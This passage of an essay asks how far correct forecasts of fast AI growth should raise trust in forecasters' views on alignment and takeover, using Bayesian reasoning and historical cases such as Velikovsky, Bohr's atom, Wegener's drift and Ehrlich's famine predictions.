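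The calculation assumes that a source who is reliable about growth is also reliable about alignment. But a forecaster might understand well how fast computing power grows and have no special insight into what a trained network will end up pursuing. If there is only an even chance that the correct growth prediction is evidence about alignment, the new credence is 0.38, halfway between 0.32 and 0.44.

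Even that might be generous. *Futurism's Track Record* gives one reader's impressions of many old technology predictions, not a systematic count. It reports that futurists were far better than the educated opinion of their time at judging what would become technically feasible, but were often too optimistic about dates and as bad as everyone else at predicting long-term social consequences. Fast growth is mainly a claim about feasibility and dates, whereas takeover also depends on how companies and governments behave. The even chance is a guess, and experiments on whether forecasting skill carries over between subjects could provide a better estimate.

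### When the reasons are public

The Newstein example works because nobody knows Newstein's reasons. Yudkowsky (2007) argues in *Argument Screens Off Authority* that a speaker's authority matters much less once the reasons are known. If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each assert something surprising about rocks, a listener should believe the geologist. But if both then present equally good technical arguments, the references check out, and the listener knows enough to follow them, the geologist has at best a minor advantage.

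An expert's belief is evidence because true claims tend to have good arguments for them, and experts respond to those arguments. A listener who has the whole argument already has what the expert's belief was a sign of. In symbols,

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

MIRI has published a book-length case that alignment is hard. A reader who has worked through it and settled on a credence of 0.35 in its conclusion should stay close to 0.35 when the growth forecast comes true, because that success doesn't strengthen any step in the argument. Yudkowsky's record therefore matters little, by his own standard, to people who can assess the argument themselves.

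The source's reliability still matters a bit to someone who has read the argument. Yudkowsky grants that a good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and that judging a step sometimes takes decades of experience. The first commenter on the post adds that published arguments are often only a small part of what convinced the person making them. So suppose the observer who has read MIRI's case gives hard alignment a probability of 0.40 if the source is reliable and 0.32 if it is not. The correct prediction then raises their credence from 0.336 to 0.352, a rise of less than 0.02, compared with 0.12 for the observer who knew only that the source had made the claim.

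It is hard to know whether one can really follow the argument. Another commenter points out that the audiences of popular cranks also believe they understand the technical details, and that one hidden flaw can ruin an argument that otherwise looks fine. Most people who read about alignment are probably somewhere between the two observers, so they should give the source's record some weight, though less than they would give Newstein's.

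### Counting hits and counting forecasters

A longer record would justify more trust. Two independent correct predictions would raise the source's reliability from 0.20 to 0.64. Five would raise it to 0.97, and the probability that alignment is hard would then be 0.78.

However, five correct forecasts may all follow from one assumption. Someone who assumed that AI companies would keep training larger models, and that larger models would keep getting better, could have made correct forecasts about coding tests, mathematics tests, chip sales, data centres and electricity use. Once the first forecast came true, the other four were likely to come true as well, whether the assumption came from insight or luck. Suppose that after one correct forecast, the next has a 0.95 probability of being correct if the source is reliable and 0.90 if it is unreliable. A second correct forecast then raises the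 probability that the source is reliable only from 0.40 to 0.41.

Real forecasts have this problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey about five AI benchmarks and notes that the scores are quite correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability. A forecaster who predicted that capability correctly would have predicted most of the scores well.

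The same reasoning applies to the number of people who agree. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. He uses Bayes' rule to show that a second believer adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. Even a follower who copies the guru only 40% of the time adds nothing if that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false. So a thousand people who took their view of alignment from Yudkowsky count for about as much as Yudkowsky alone. A person who read Yudkowsky, looked hard for objections and was then persuaded counts for more, because they might have rejected the claim if it were false.

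A sceptic might also say that someone was bound to be right. If 100 forecasters each have a 5% chance of success, independently of one another, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95^100 = 0.994.

The fact that somebody predicted fast AI growth is therefore almost no evidence that anybody had insight. A particular forecaster's success can still be evidence that this forecaster is reliable. Suppose one of the 100 is reliable, with an 80% chance of success, and the other 99 each have a 5% chance. On average, the reliable forecaster will produce 0.8 hits and the others 4.95. A forecaster picked at random from those who succeeded then has a probability of about 0.8 / 5.75, or 14%, of being reliable. This is far above the initial 1%, although luck is still the more likely explanation.

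The answer would still be 0.14 with 10,000 forecasters in the same proportions. The size of the crowd matters only through the prior, because an observer who notices a source after it succeeds should start from the share of reliable people in the whole crowd. If the source seems impressive only because it was right, starting from 0.2 for that reason counts the same success twice.

One way to avoid this is to choose forecasters without looking at their results. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those whose predictions were old enough to check. Ray Kurzweil, probably the most famous of them, was right 7% of the time. A prior of 0.2 looks high for bold forecasters in general.

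### Matthews's change of mind

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to an effective altruism conference and was surprised that most people there wanted to talk about AI risk. He argued in Vox that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting the movement from the world's poorest people and from animals. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he calls it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong.

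Matthews retracts the dismissal and rejects two habits of thought behind it. He had assumed that if AI were so important, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it, and he disliked anything that sounded like futurism. He does not say that he should have adopted the group's exact assessment of the dangers, and he points out that the people he met in 2015 disagreed about this and still do. They were all open to the idea that AI would probably improve quickly and might transform society.

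A source's mistake can also reduce trust in its other views. Someone who doubted AI takeover mainly because established institutions ignored it now has less reason to trust those institutions' silence, and should put more weight on the arguments. But computer scientists who misjudged the speed of progress may still be right about its dangers.

Matthews goes further and says he now trusts this community "much, much more". He had noticed the group eleven years earlier, so he at least did not pick it out because it succeeded. He calls the extra trust a "blunt heuristic" and acknowledges vast disagreement within the community.

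That disagreement makes it hard to draw conclusions from the trust. Amodei and Yudkowsky both get credit for predicting fast growth. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj cites Karen Hao's account of how Amodei, then at OpenAI, pushed to train a vastly larger language model while many colleagues doubted that it would work. But Amodei thinks alignment is achievable with care, while Yudkowsky thinks it is far out of reach, so an observer who comes to trust both more has no obvious reason to become more pessimistic or more optimistic about alignment. The observer does have more reason to accept that takeover is a serious danger, since both men believe it.

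Matthews cites several forecasts to support his trust. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, and Matthews reports that it was on track for $650–700 billion. Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who came from the same circles, made forecasts in late 2024 about AI in 2025. In the survey of 421 people that Epoch AI analysed, Cotra ranked third and Wildeford fourteenth.

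These are good results, and both forecasters committed to their predictions in advance. But the survey covered benchmark scores, OpenAI's ratings of dangerous capabilities, company revenue and public concern, not whether alignment is hard. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later, so the results don't show which group to trust on timing. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* similarly observes that the rigorously graded forecasts are the quantitative ones about benchmarks and revenue.

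Cotra's longer-range record is weaker. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra's earlier model of AI timelines underestimated the growth of effective computing power, and that even a revised median date of 2043 now seems late. Cotra's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a January forecast of the length of software tasks AI could manage looked too conservative by March. These underestimates hardly help people who doubted AI, but they are a reason not to treat Cotra's estimates as exact.

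An observer who trusts Cotra more should also move towards Cotra's beliefs. In January 2026 Cotra put the chance that AI would irrecoverably escape human control by the end of the year at 0.5%. Cotra's success in the survey is a reason to take that number seriously, but no particular reason to adopt MIRI's much more pessimistic view.

Matthews includes a counterexample from the Extropians, an online group of libertarian technology enthusiasts in the 1990s. In 1995, Eric Drexler, Nick Szabo and five other members estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and machines that reproduce by eating asteroids. Tabarrok (2023) looks back at these estimates in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*. Matthews calls the episode a case of speculation "going badly wrong".

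The counterexample is more closely connected to the AI group than his brief mention suggests. *A Double Feature on The Extropians* names Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* shaped the early debate about AI risk, among the prominent Extropians. In the example above, a miss has a probability of 0.2 for a reliable source and 0.7 for an unreliable one. After one hit and one miss, the probability that the source is reliable would therefore fall from 0.20 to 0.16.

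It would be unfair to hold what seven Extropians said in 1995 against everyone who now works on AI safety. For the same reason, one member's correct predictions shouldn't count fully in favour of the others. A record for the whole community has to include its members' correct predictions and their wrong ones.

Matthews's practical conclusion is more modest than "much, much more" suggests. He used to dismiss forecasts of 30% annual economic growth outright; now he is extremely sceptical but will listen. He compares such forecasters to Edward Keenan, a historian who thought the collectivisation of Soviet farms mattered more than the Bolshevik Revolution. People could call Keenan crazy, but nobody would call him a fool. One important correct prediction is enough to justify hearing someone out, because doing so requires only a small probability that they are right.

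### Predicting AI and making it safer

Several people replied that the group's foresight had not necessarily done any good. henryaj argues that it may have made things worse. Christiano and Amodei, both early effective altruists, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training step that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant. Others in the movement helped work out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with size and so made very large training runs a safer investment. Amodei then left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable models. henryaj admits that all this might have happened anyway.

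One reader who had long been sceptical of AI safety work could not name an alignment breakthrough by MIRI or Redwood Research, another safety organisation, and suspected that companies would have studied the insides of their models anyway, because customers do not want a black box. Another reader, who had once considered AI a "nothingburger", answered that the group had been right about AI's trajectory, which was a huge update by itself, and that whether the group had changed the risk was "a different debate".

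A defender of the movement listed government AI safety institutes, independent evaluators and programmes that train researchers. Someone else objected that these were all intermediate steps, whereas the sceptic had asked whether they make a catastrophe less likely and whether they would have existed without the movement. The defender replied that AI had not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one.

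That reply is reasonable, but it means the movement has no record of success at reducing catastrophic risk for an observer to rely on. Predicting a technology and influencing it for the better take different skills. A donor choosing whom to fund, or an official choosing whose advice to follow, needs evidence about the second, and the growth forecast provides very little.

Another reader wanted to extend Matthews's trust to people who say AI welfare deserves attention, such as Kyle Fish, who works on it at Anthropic, and the philosophers Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and David Chalmers. The reader thought their claim sounds as implausible today as the claim that AI would transform everything did in 2015.

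This is a fine argument for listening to them, but it is weak as a source effect because most of the trust would pass to people who did not make the successful forecast. They resemble the people who did mainly in making a claim that sounds strange, and the Extropians' asteroid eaters sounded strange too. The reader has a better case with Amanda Askell, whom Matthews met in 2015 and whom the reader identifies as lead author of an Anthropic document acknowledging uncertainty about Claude's moral status. But Askell had not yet moved to AI safety full-time when they met. The case for AI welfare depends much more on arguments about consciousness and moral status, which anyone can examine, than on who was right about growth.

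### What a novice can check

Goldman asks how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with each, others' appraisals of the experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five, though a novice who cannot judge answers in the expert's field would seem unable to tell whether the expert's past answers were right. He replies that a claim a novice cannot judge at one time may be easy for them to check later. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens.

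A novice can now check predictions of fast AI growth in this way, but still cannot check anyone's answer to whether people can align a system far more capable than themselves. Goldman also wants an expert to be right repeatedly, and on questions with so many possible answers that a lucky guess is unlikely, such as which sequence of steps will land a spacecraft on the moon. The question of whether AI progress will be fast or slow has few possible answers. A forecast that gives a figure and a date is harder to get right by luck, so it deserves more credit.

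The other kinds of evidence are harder to use. Goldman suggests that a novice watching experts debate can check whether one side answers every objection while the other cannot, but he warns that quick, polished replies may show only debating skill. MIRI and its critics have each offered answers to the other's main points, so neither side clearly wins by this test on alignment. Agreement among experts helps only to the extent that they reached their views independently, which is hard to establish in a community whose members read and fund one another.

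Interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. AI executives benefit if people believe that their products are powerful and that careful companies can control them. Safety organisations raise money by warning of danger. Matthews discloses in the post that he now works for the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. These interests don't make the claims false, but Goldman notes that a bias shared by a whole research group is especially hard for outsiders to detect, because the colleagues who might vouch for a claim share the bias.

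Goldman does allow trust to spread from proven experts to the people they train or recommend. This is probably the best justification for trusting a community and not just the individuals who made the successful forecasts. But it works only within the field where the experts proved themselves. Cotra could reasonably vouch for another forecaster of AI benchmarks. On whether alignment is hard, the most useful people to consult would be those who have repeatedly and correctly predicted how AI systems behave after training, whatever they once said about the speed of progress.

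## False scientific theories that predicted correctly

People who trust a source because it was right about surprising things will sometimes trust the wrong source. Immanuel Velikovsky, a psychiatrist by training, predicted two facts about the planets that hardly any astronomers expected, and astronomers confirmed both between 1955 and 1962. He also believed that Venus was a former comet that had nearly hit the Earth about 3,500 years ago.

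### Velikovsky's two predictions

Velikovsky's book *Worlds in Collision* came out in April 1950 and spent eleven weeks at the top of the New York Times bestseller list. It compared myths and ancient texts from many cultures and read them as memories of real catastrophes. In Greek myth, for example, Athena springs from the head of Zeus. Velikovsky took Zeus to be the planet Jupiter and Athena to be Venus, and concluded that Jupiter had ejected Venus. According to velikovsky.info, a site devoted to his work, he thought Venus then passed close to the Earth, came back 52 years later and stopped the Earth's rotation for a while. He also thought Mars made close approaches in the eighth and seventh centuries BCE, before the planets settled into their present orbits.

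Velikovsky argued that if Venus had gone through all this within the last few thousand years, it "must still be hot". In a lecture at Princeton in October 1953, he added that Jupiter probably sends out radio noise. Eighteen months later, Bernard Burke and Kenneth Franklin of the Carnegie Institution announced that they had by chance picked up strong radio signals from Jupiter. Estimates of Venus's surface temperature stayed mild for longer, with one from 1959 at 17.5°C, but by 1961 radio measurements had put it at almost 600 kelvin (more than 300°C).

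In December 1962 the journal *Science* printed *On the Recent Discoveries Concerning Jupiter and Venus*, a letter from Valentine Bargmann, a physicist at Princeton, and Lloyd Motz, an astronomer at Columbia. They said they disagreed with Velikovsky's theories, but they granted him priority for both predictions and urged scientists to re-examine his other conclusions objectively.

### How much the predictions were worth

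Bargmann and Motz quoted an astronomer who said that Venus was much hotter than anyone would have predicted, but they did not mention Rupert Wildt. According to *Venus & Mars* (2025), part of a history of climate science from the American Institute of Physics, Wildt roughly calculated in 1940 how much heat the carbon dioxide on Venus would trap. He got a surface temperature of about 400 kelvin, above the boiling point of water. The true figure is around 750, but he had the right cause ten years before *Worlds in Collision*. In 1960 Carl Sagan, then a doctoral student, showed that a greenhouse effect could also account for the much higher temperatures measured by radio.

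Velikovsky was wrong about why Venus is hot. If the planet were still cooling from recent collisions, it would give off more heat than it receives from the sun. The Christian Science Monitor's *Velikovsky* (1980) reports that the two amounts balance, and quotes the space writer James Oberg, who considered the extra heat central to Velikovsky's argument. Wildt and Velikovsky both expected a hot surface, so measuring the heat balance could decide between them in a way that finding a hot surface could not.

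The prediction was also vague. The philosopher Peter Vickers points out that any temperature above about 50°C would have counted as "hot" (Vickers, in *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, 2013). The Jupiter prediction had little to do with the theory, since Jupiter could emit radio noise whether or not it had ever ejected a planet. Sagan, quoted in velikovsky.info's *Velikovsky's predictions*, noted that the signals come from charged particles trapped in Jupiter's magnetic field, and that nothing in Velikovsky's main claims leads to them.

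Burke and Franklin were blunter when Velikovsky's publisher wrote to them in 1955. They replied that anyone who speculated so freely would score "an occasional near miss" (Velikovsky reproduced the reply in *A Near Miss*). Many of Velikovsky's predictions did fail. He expected petroleum gases on Venus, whose atmosphere is almost entirely carbon dioxide. He expected plenty of neon on Mars, and polar caps made of something like the biblical manna. He thought astronauts on the moon would feel frequent moonquakes, which turned out to be rare and too weak to notice.

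Velikovsky's record looked much better in 1962, before most of these failures came to light. Harry Hess, a Princeton geologist, wrote to him in March 1963 that he knew of no specific prediction by Velikovsky that had proved false. Newspapers had even wrongly reported that the Mariner 2 spacecraft had found hydrocarbons on Venus.

Even if every prediction had come true, Velikovsky's theory would still have been unlikely. Suppose an astronomer in 1950 gave it a one in a million chance of being true, because planets moving as he described would violate the conservation of energy and angular momentum. Suppose also that both predictions were certain to succeed if the theory was true, and that each had an independent one in ten chance of succeeding if it was false. The two successes together would then have a likelihood ratio of 100, raising the theory's probability to about one in 10,000.

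Bargmann and Motz were right to grant Velikovsky priority for the two predictions. It was also reasonable to ask for tests of specific claims that a telescope or spacecraft could settle, such as hydrocarbons on Venus. Asking scientists to re-examine his conclusions in general was harder to justify, because the successes did not resolve the objection from physics, and Wildt's and Sagan's papers already offered a better explanation for the more impressive one, Venus's heat.

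Some of Velikovsky's opponents argued badly, which may be partly why the letter seemed necessary. Juergens, a supporter of Velikovsky, reports in *The Velikovsky Affair* that the Harvard astronomer Donald Menzel dismissed any apparent success of the theory as "pure chance" because most scientists rejected it. By that reasoning, no correct prediction could count in favor of a theory that most scientists reject. Menzel also objected that "hot" is relative, because liquid air is hot compared with liquid helium. He would have done better to cite Wildt.

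### Giving credit only to the parts that did the work

Velikovsky is an extreme case, but respectable theories have also predicted correctly and turned out to be false. This is a problem for scientific realists, philosophers who argue that a scientific theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were not at least roughly true. In 1981 Larry Laudan answered them with a list of successful theories that scientists had since abandoned. It included the theories of phlogiston, a substance that burning things were thought to release; caloric, a weightless fluid thought to be heat; and the ether, a material thought to fill space and carry light waves.

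Realists responded by counting only novel predictions as success, which removed most of Laudan's examples. Philip Kitcher in 1993 and Stathis Psillos in 1999 then argued that a successful prediction supports only the working posits, the parts of the theory needed to derive it. Kitcher called the other parts "idle wheels". For example, Laplace calculated the speed of sound in air by assuming that compression releases caloric. Psillos argues that the calculation needs only the assumption that compression releases heat, whatever heat is, so its success did not support the existence of caloric.

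Psillos also defined a "working posit", and Lyons (2006) quotes and criticises the definition in *Scientific Realism and the Stratagema de Divide et Impera*. Suppose that a hypothesis H, together with other assumptions, implies a prediction. H is a working posit if the other assumptions do not imply the prediction without H, and if no other available hypothesis could replace H in the derivation without being contrived for the purpose. Lyons objects that "available" could mean available when the scientist made the prediction, when others confirmed it, or later. He also thinks the second condition is irrelevant, because the existence of a substitute does not change which hypothesis the scientist used.

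Lyons would give credit to everything that led the scientist to the prediction, including mystical beliefs and mistakes. Kepler believed that a kind of soul turns the sun and that the sun's rays push the planets around, and these beliefs led him to predict correctly that the sun rotates. By Lyons's standard, the solar soul contributed to a successful novel prediction, which counts against realism.

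Alai (2021), in *The Historical Challenge to Realism and Essential Deployment*, replies with a simpler condition: a successful prediction supports H only if no weaker claim contained in H would have been enough to derive it. He imagines a version of Newton's theory in which a demigod lives inside every body and attracts the demigods in other bodies with exactly the force that Newton described. This theory makes all of Newton's predictions, but the law of force is enough to derive them, so their success doesn't support the claim about demigods, which is an irrelevant conjunct in the sense used earlier.

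Alai's condition works well for the demigod example but less well for Kepler's prediction that the sun spins. Alai proposes that Kepler needed only the weaker idea that the solar system turns around the sun's centre like a flexible disc, and says that this already implies a spinning sun. But planets could circle a sun that did not spin. The idea implies a spinning sun only if the sun is part of the turning disc, and assuming that comes close to assuming that the sun spins.

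Lyons collected a number of false theories with novel successes, and Vickers expanded the collection to twenty. One is a formula for the distances of the planets that Titius published in 1766. With the Earth's distance from the sun set at 10, it gives

distance = 4 + 3 × 2^n,

where n is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. For n = 6 the formula gives 196, and when Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781 its distance was about 192. This is much more precise than "hot". Yet the next value is 388, and Neptune is at about 301.

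Vickers also separates the premises of a prediction from the beliefs that merely inspired someone to look for it. Eighteenth-century telescope lenses put coloured fringes around everything. Chester Moor Hall and John Dollond noticed that people see no such fringes with the naked eye, and supposed that the eye cancels them by passing light through two different materials. They combined two kinds of glass, and the fringes disappeared. In fact, the eye does produce fringes, and the brain removes them. The false belief about the eye gave the lens makers the idea, but their design depended on how each kind of glass bends light.

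Fear of takeover may have influenced AI forecasting in a similar way. Someone who worries that AI could be catastrophic has a strong reason to study its progress earlier and more carefully than other people. The worry could then explain why that person predicted fast growth, even if it wasn't a premise of the prediction. In that case, the prediction's success wouldn't support the worry.

### Bohr and the light from helium

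Vickers's list also includes Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, which is a good case for checking assumptions one at a time because the derivation is short. Bohr wanted to explain why a glowing gas gives off light only at certain wavelengths. He assumed the following:

1. An electron circles a nucleus that has Z units of positive charge, and electrical attraction holds it in its orbit.
2. The electron can follow only those orbits in which its angular momentum is a whole number n times h/2π, where h is Planck's constant.
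3. The atom gives off light when the electron drops from a higher orbit to a lower one, and the frequency of the light is the energy lost divided by h.

The first two assumptions determine the energy of each orbit, in electronvolts:

E = −13.6 × Z² / n².

Adding the third gives the wavelength λ of the light from a drop between orbits n₂ and n₁:

1/λ = R × Z² × (1/n₁² − 1/n₂²),

where R is a constant already known from experiments on hydrogen. Hydrogen has Z = 1. Ionised helium, which has lost one of its two electrons, has Z = 2, so each of its wavelengths should be a quarter of the corresponding one for hydrogen. The drop from orbit 4 to orbit 3, for instance, gives infrared light of 1,875 nanometres in hydrogen and should give blue light of about 469 nanometres in ionised helium.

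Astronomers and laboratory researchers had already seen some of these lines but attributed them to hydrogen. Bohr said they came from helium, and experiments soon showed that he was right. When a critic pointed out that the measured ratio was 4.0016, not exactly 4, Bohr corrected for the slight motion of the nucleus and got 4.00163, a match that would be very hard to get by luck.

Yet electrons do not travel in orbits. Bohr's second assumption also gives an electron at the lowest level of hydrogen one unit of orbital angular momentum, but in modern physics it has none. Alai, following later work by Vickers, argues that Bohr needed only the weaker claim that an electron's energy is limited to certain values. Bohr could have noticed this in 1913, although he may have been unable to conceive of fixed energies without fixed orbits.

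This is right about the last step of the derivation. Anyone who has the formula for the energies and the third assumption can calculate the wavelengths without mentioning orbits. But the bare claim that energies are fixed does not specify their values, and Bohr got the formula from the orbits. Vickers accepts that the realist's answer in this case leaves important questions open. An assumption that is not needed for the final step of an argument can still have been needed for an earlier one, so it matters how far back one checks.

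### Telling which parts matter before the theory fails

Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, objects that the scientists who used theories involving orbits and caloric could not tell that these were idle, though it is easy to say so now that physicists have given them up. He gives three examples of scientists who considered whether their theory could do without an assumption and wrongly concluded that it could not. James Clerk Maxwell argued that light needs a material medium because energy travelling between two bodies must be in some substance on the way. Lavoisier found it hard to conceive of heat without a fluid. August Weismann argued that different kinds of cell must contain different hereditary material, but nearly all the cells in a body contain the same material.

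If scientists of that quality misjudged their own theories, people today may misjudge theirs. Vickers has had to reconsider his own judgment of one theory. In the 1880s Gustav Kirchhoff predicted very accurately the patterns that light makes after passing through an opening in a screen. He assumed that the light inside the opening behaves as if the screen were not there. Later calculations showed that this assumption was badly wrong. In 2011 Vickers and Juha Saatsi presented the case as a successful prediction that depended on a false assumption. Two years later, Vickers wrote that they had overlooked the possibility that the prediction depended on only part of what Kirchhoff assumed. Whether it did is still an open technical question.

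Vickers proposes a method that does not rely on hindsight. One starts with an impressive prediction whose derivation is clear and works backwards, keeping only as much of the assumptions at each step as the next step strictly requires. He admits the method is incomplete. The weaker claim that things behave *as if* an assumption were true would give the same prediction, so the method might remove everything a realist wants to keep. It is also often unclear how much content a step strictly requires. He more modestly suggests looking for parts that contribute nothing to the prediction and leaving open exactly which of the others do contribute.

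The modest version is enough for someone assessing a worldview, and Stanford's examples do little to undermine it. Maxwell, Lavoisier and Weismann all mistook a dispensable assumption for an indispensable one. A single derivation that does without an assumption shows that it is dispensable, but showing that it is indispensable requires ruling out every other way of reaching the prediction, including ways nobody has thought of.

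### Predicting a fact and explaining it afterwards

Velikovsky's admirers stressed that he had made his predictions before the discoveries. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the timing should matter. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, counts William Whewell and Charles Peirce among those who thought a successful prediction supports a theory more than does a fact the theorist already knew and built into it. John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes disagreed.

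A successful prediction may deserve more weight than a fit to a known fact, because a theorist who adjusts a theory to fit a fact will naturally end up with one that fits. The objection is that the theory and the fact are the same whichever came first. If general relativity had appeared after astronomers measured how much the sun bends starlight, it would have implied the same amount of bending, so it would be odd to trust it less because Einstein already knew the measurement.

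Many philosophers therefore care more about whether the theorist used a fact to build the theory than about when the fact became known. Lyons calls a prediction use-novel if the theorist did not use the predicted fact this way, even if people already knew it. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than half a century when Einstein explained it. The explanation still counted strongly in favour of general relativity, because the theory has no adjustable number that he could have tuned to make it fit.

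Bayes' rule shows why tuning matters. Suppose an experiment has ten possible results. A rigid theory gives one of them a probability of 1. A flexible theory could fit any of the ten and gives each a probability of 0.1. If the result the rigid theory predicts occurs, it favours that theory by ten to one, whether the theories came before or after the experiment.

Syrjänen concludes that novelty gives a modest advantage at best, and only in limited circumstances. He puts more weight on how specific a theory's implications are and how much they cover. This seems right in principle, but outsiders can seldom tell how much a theorist privately adjusted a theory, while they can easily check when a prediction was published. When someone explains a chatbot's behaviour after seeing it, their theory may be rigid or very flexible, but a forecast published a year earlier could not have been tuned to the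 result.

However, the fact that a prediction was made early is not evidence for a theory's other claims. Velikovsky was right about Venus years early and about Jupiter eighteen months early, but his being early did not show that the Earth had once stopped turning.

### Wegener's continents

A theory can also have a correct main claim and a wrong explanation. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and the same fossils and rock formations appear on both sides of the Atlantic. He wrongly suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides had moved the continents.

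The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak, and most geologists rejected drift for decades. Jeffreys was right about the forces, but in the 1960s evidence from the sea floor showed that the continents do move, as parts of large plates. Harry Hess, the geologist who had written to Velikovsky, helped explain how they move by proposing that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards.

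Wegener inferred continental drift from coastlines, rocks and fossils, not from the forces he proposed to explain it, so the case for drift could survive without those forces. The lack of any known force strong enough was still a fair reason for doubt, but many geologists gave it too much weight. Critics of the AI risk worldview could make the same mistake. Showing that one imagined route to takeover would not work makes takeover somewhat less likely if that route was one of the main ones, but it does not refute the other arguments for expecting takeover.

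### Was the doubtful claim needed?

When someone says that a successful prediction supports a doubtful claim, these cases suggest listing the premises that lead to the prediction, removing the doubtful claim, and checking whether the prediction still follows. If it does, the success doesn't support the claim as a premise needed for the prediction, though it may support the claim through some other connection.

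A prediction supports a claim only weakly if the best available derivation doesn't need that claim, even if the forecaster's own derivation did. Velikovsky derived a hot Venus from the planetary collisions he proposed, so a test of his reasoning alone would give the collisions credit. But Wildt made the same prediction from carbon dioxide, without any collisions. Similarly, a forecaster might have expected fast AI progress because programs would soon rewrite their own code. Until recently, most of the progress came from larger neural networks and more training. The forecaster would have been right about the speed, but that would be little evidence for their theory of how AI improves.

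Fast growth follows from the two premises already mentioned, that companies would keep training larger models and that larger models would keep getting better. The forecast fails without the second premise, so its success supports that premise. Other parts of the AI bundle also depend on it. The superintelligence forecast requires capabilities to keep rising, and MIRI's argument requires AI that can carry out long, complicated projects. That part of each argument is better supported than it was ten years ago. But fast growth would follow even if MIRI were wrong about what such an AI would aim for, so it doesn't support MIRI's claim about those aims.

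## Reform movements and economic forecasters that were partly right

Bohr and Wegener were trying to explain natural phenomena, but people who warn about AI also want governments and companies to act, which makes them more like social reformers and economic forecasters. Some reformers and forecasters correctly predicted a trend or a danger but were wrong about its consequences or about what to do. Others urged a remedy that worked, in one case even though the theory behind it was false.

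### Population growth and famine

In 1968 the world had about three and a half billion people, and at the growth rate of the time that number would double in 37 years. That year Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, concluded in *The Population Bomb* that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate.

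Population did grow nearly that fast, passing seven billion around 2011. But the death rate fell. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed a few million people in the 1970s, not hundreds of millions. According to Our World in Data figures quoted in Human Progress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past*, famines often killed more than 10 million people a decade up to the 1960s, and now kill one to two million.

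World population grew to seven billion partly because the people Paul Ehrlich expected to starve survived. His admirers can cite that figure in his favor, but his famine forecast implied a lower one.

Ehrlich's prediction that population growth would cause famine depended on food production falling behind. He called some colleagues' plans for feeding everyone "idiotic panaceas", and thought that higher harvests would only delay the famine unless births fell too. Yet India's wheat harvest in the spring of 1968, when the book came out, was already a record, largely because of new high-yield varieties. The annual harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Deming (2023) notes in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* that food per person has risen almost continuously since then, and that the growth rate of the world's population had peaked in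 1962. Ehrlich described in the book how birth rates fall as countries industrialise, but he didn't expect this to happen in poor countries in time.

Ehrlich had some reason to worry about population growth. Norman Borlaug, who bred the new wheat, said in his 1970 Nobel lecture that it had won only a temporary success and that population growth still had to slow. Ehrlich's famine forecast was much more specific than this general worry, and a later edition of his book moved the forecast's date to "the 1970s and 1980s".

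Ehrlich's remedies were drastic. He wanted population control in the United States "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". He also endorsed a triage plan that would send no food to countries judged beyond saving, probably including India. When an Indian official proposed sterilising every man with three or more children, Ehrlich thought the United States should have pressed India to go ahead and should have offered helicopters and surgical instruments. He called this "coercion in a good cause".

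India sterilised more than 8 million people in 1976 and 1977, sometimes requiring the operation for a ration card, as Demsas (2026) recalls in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*. Indira Gandhi's government had its own reasons for the campaign, so it is hard to say how much Ehrlich contributed. Demsas's title goes too far, since Ehrlich was right about population growth, but she reasonably objects that a scientific journal's tribute to him this November put "failed predictions" in quotation marks.

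Ehrlich's last chapter, "What if I'm wrong?", compares population control to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safe choice because a believer loses nothing if God doesn't exist. He reasoned that if the famine never came, people would still be better fed, better housed and happier. That might be true of voluntary contraception, but his reasoning leaves out anyone who would have starved if America had stopped sending food to a country that turned out to be able to feed itself.

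### A bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon thought human ingenuity would overcome shortages, and in 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to a bet on the price of raw materials. Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. They put $200 on each and agreed to compare prices, adjusted for inflation, after ten years. If the five together had become more expensive, Simon would pay the difference, and if they had become cheaper, Ehrlich would. By September 1990 the adjusted prices of all five had fallen, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.

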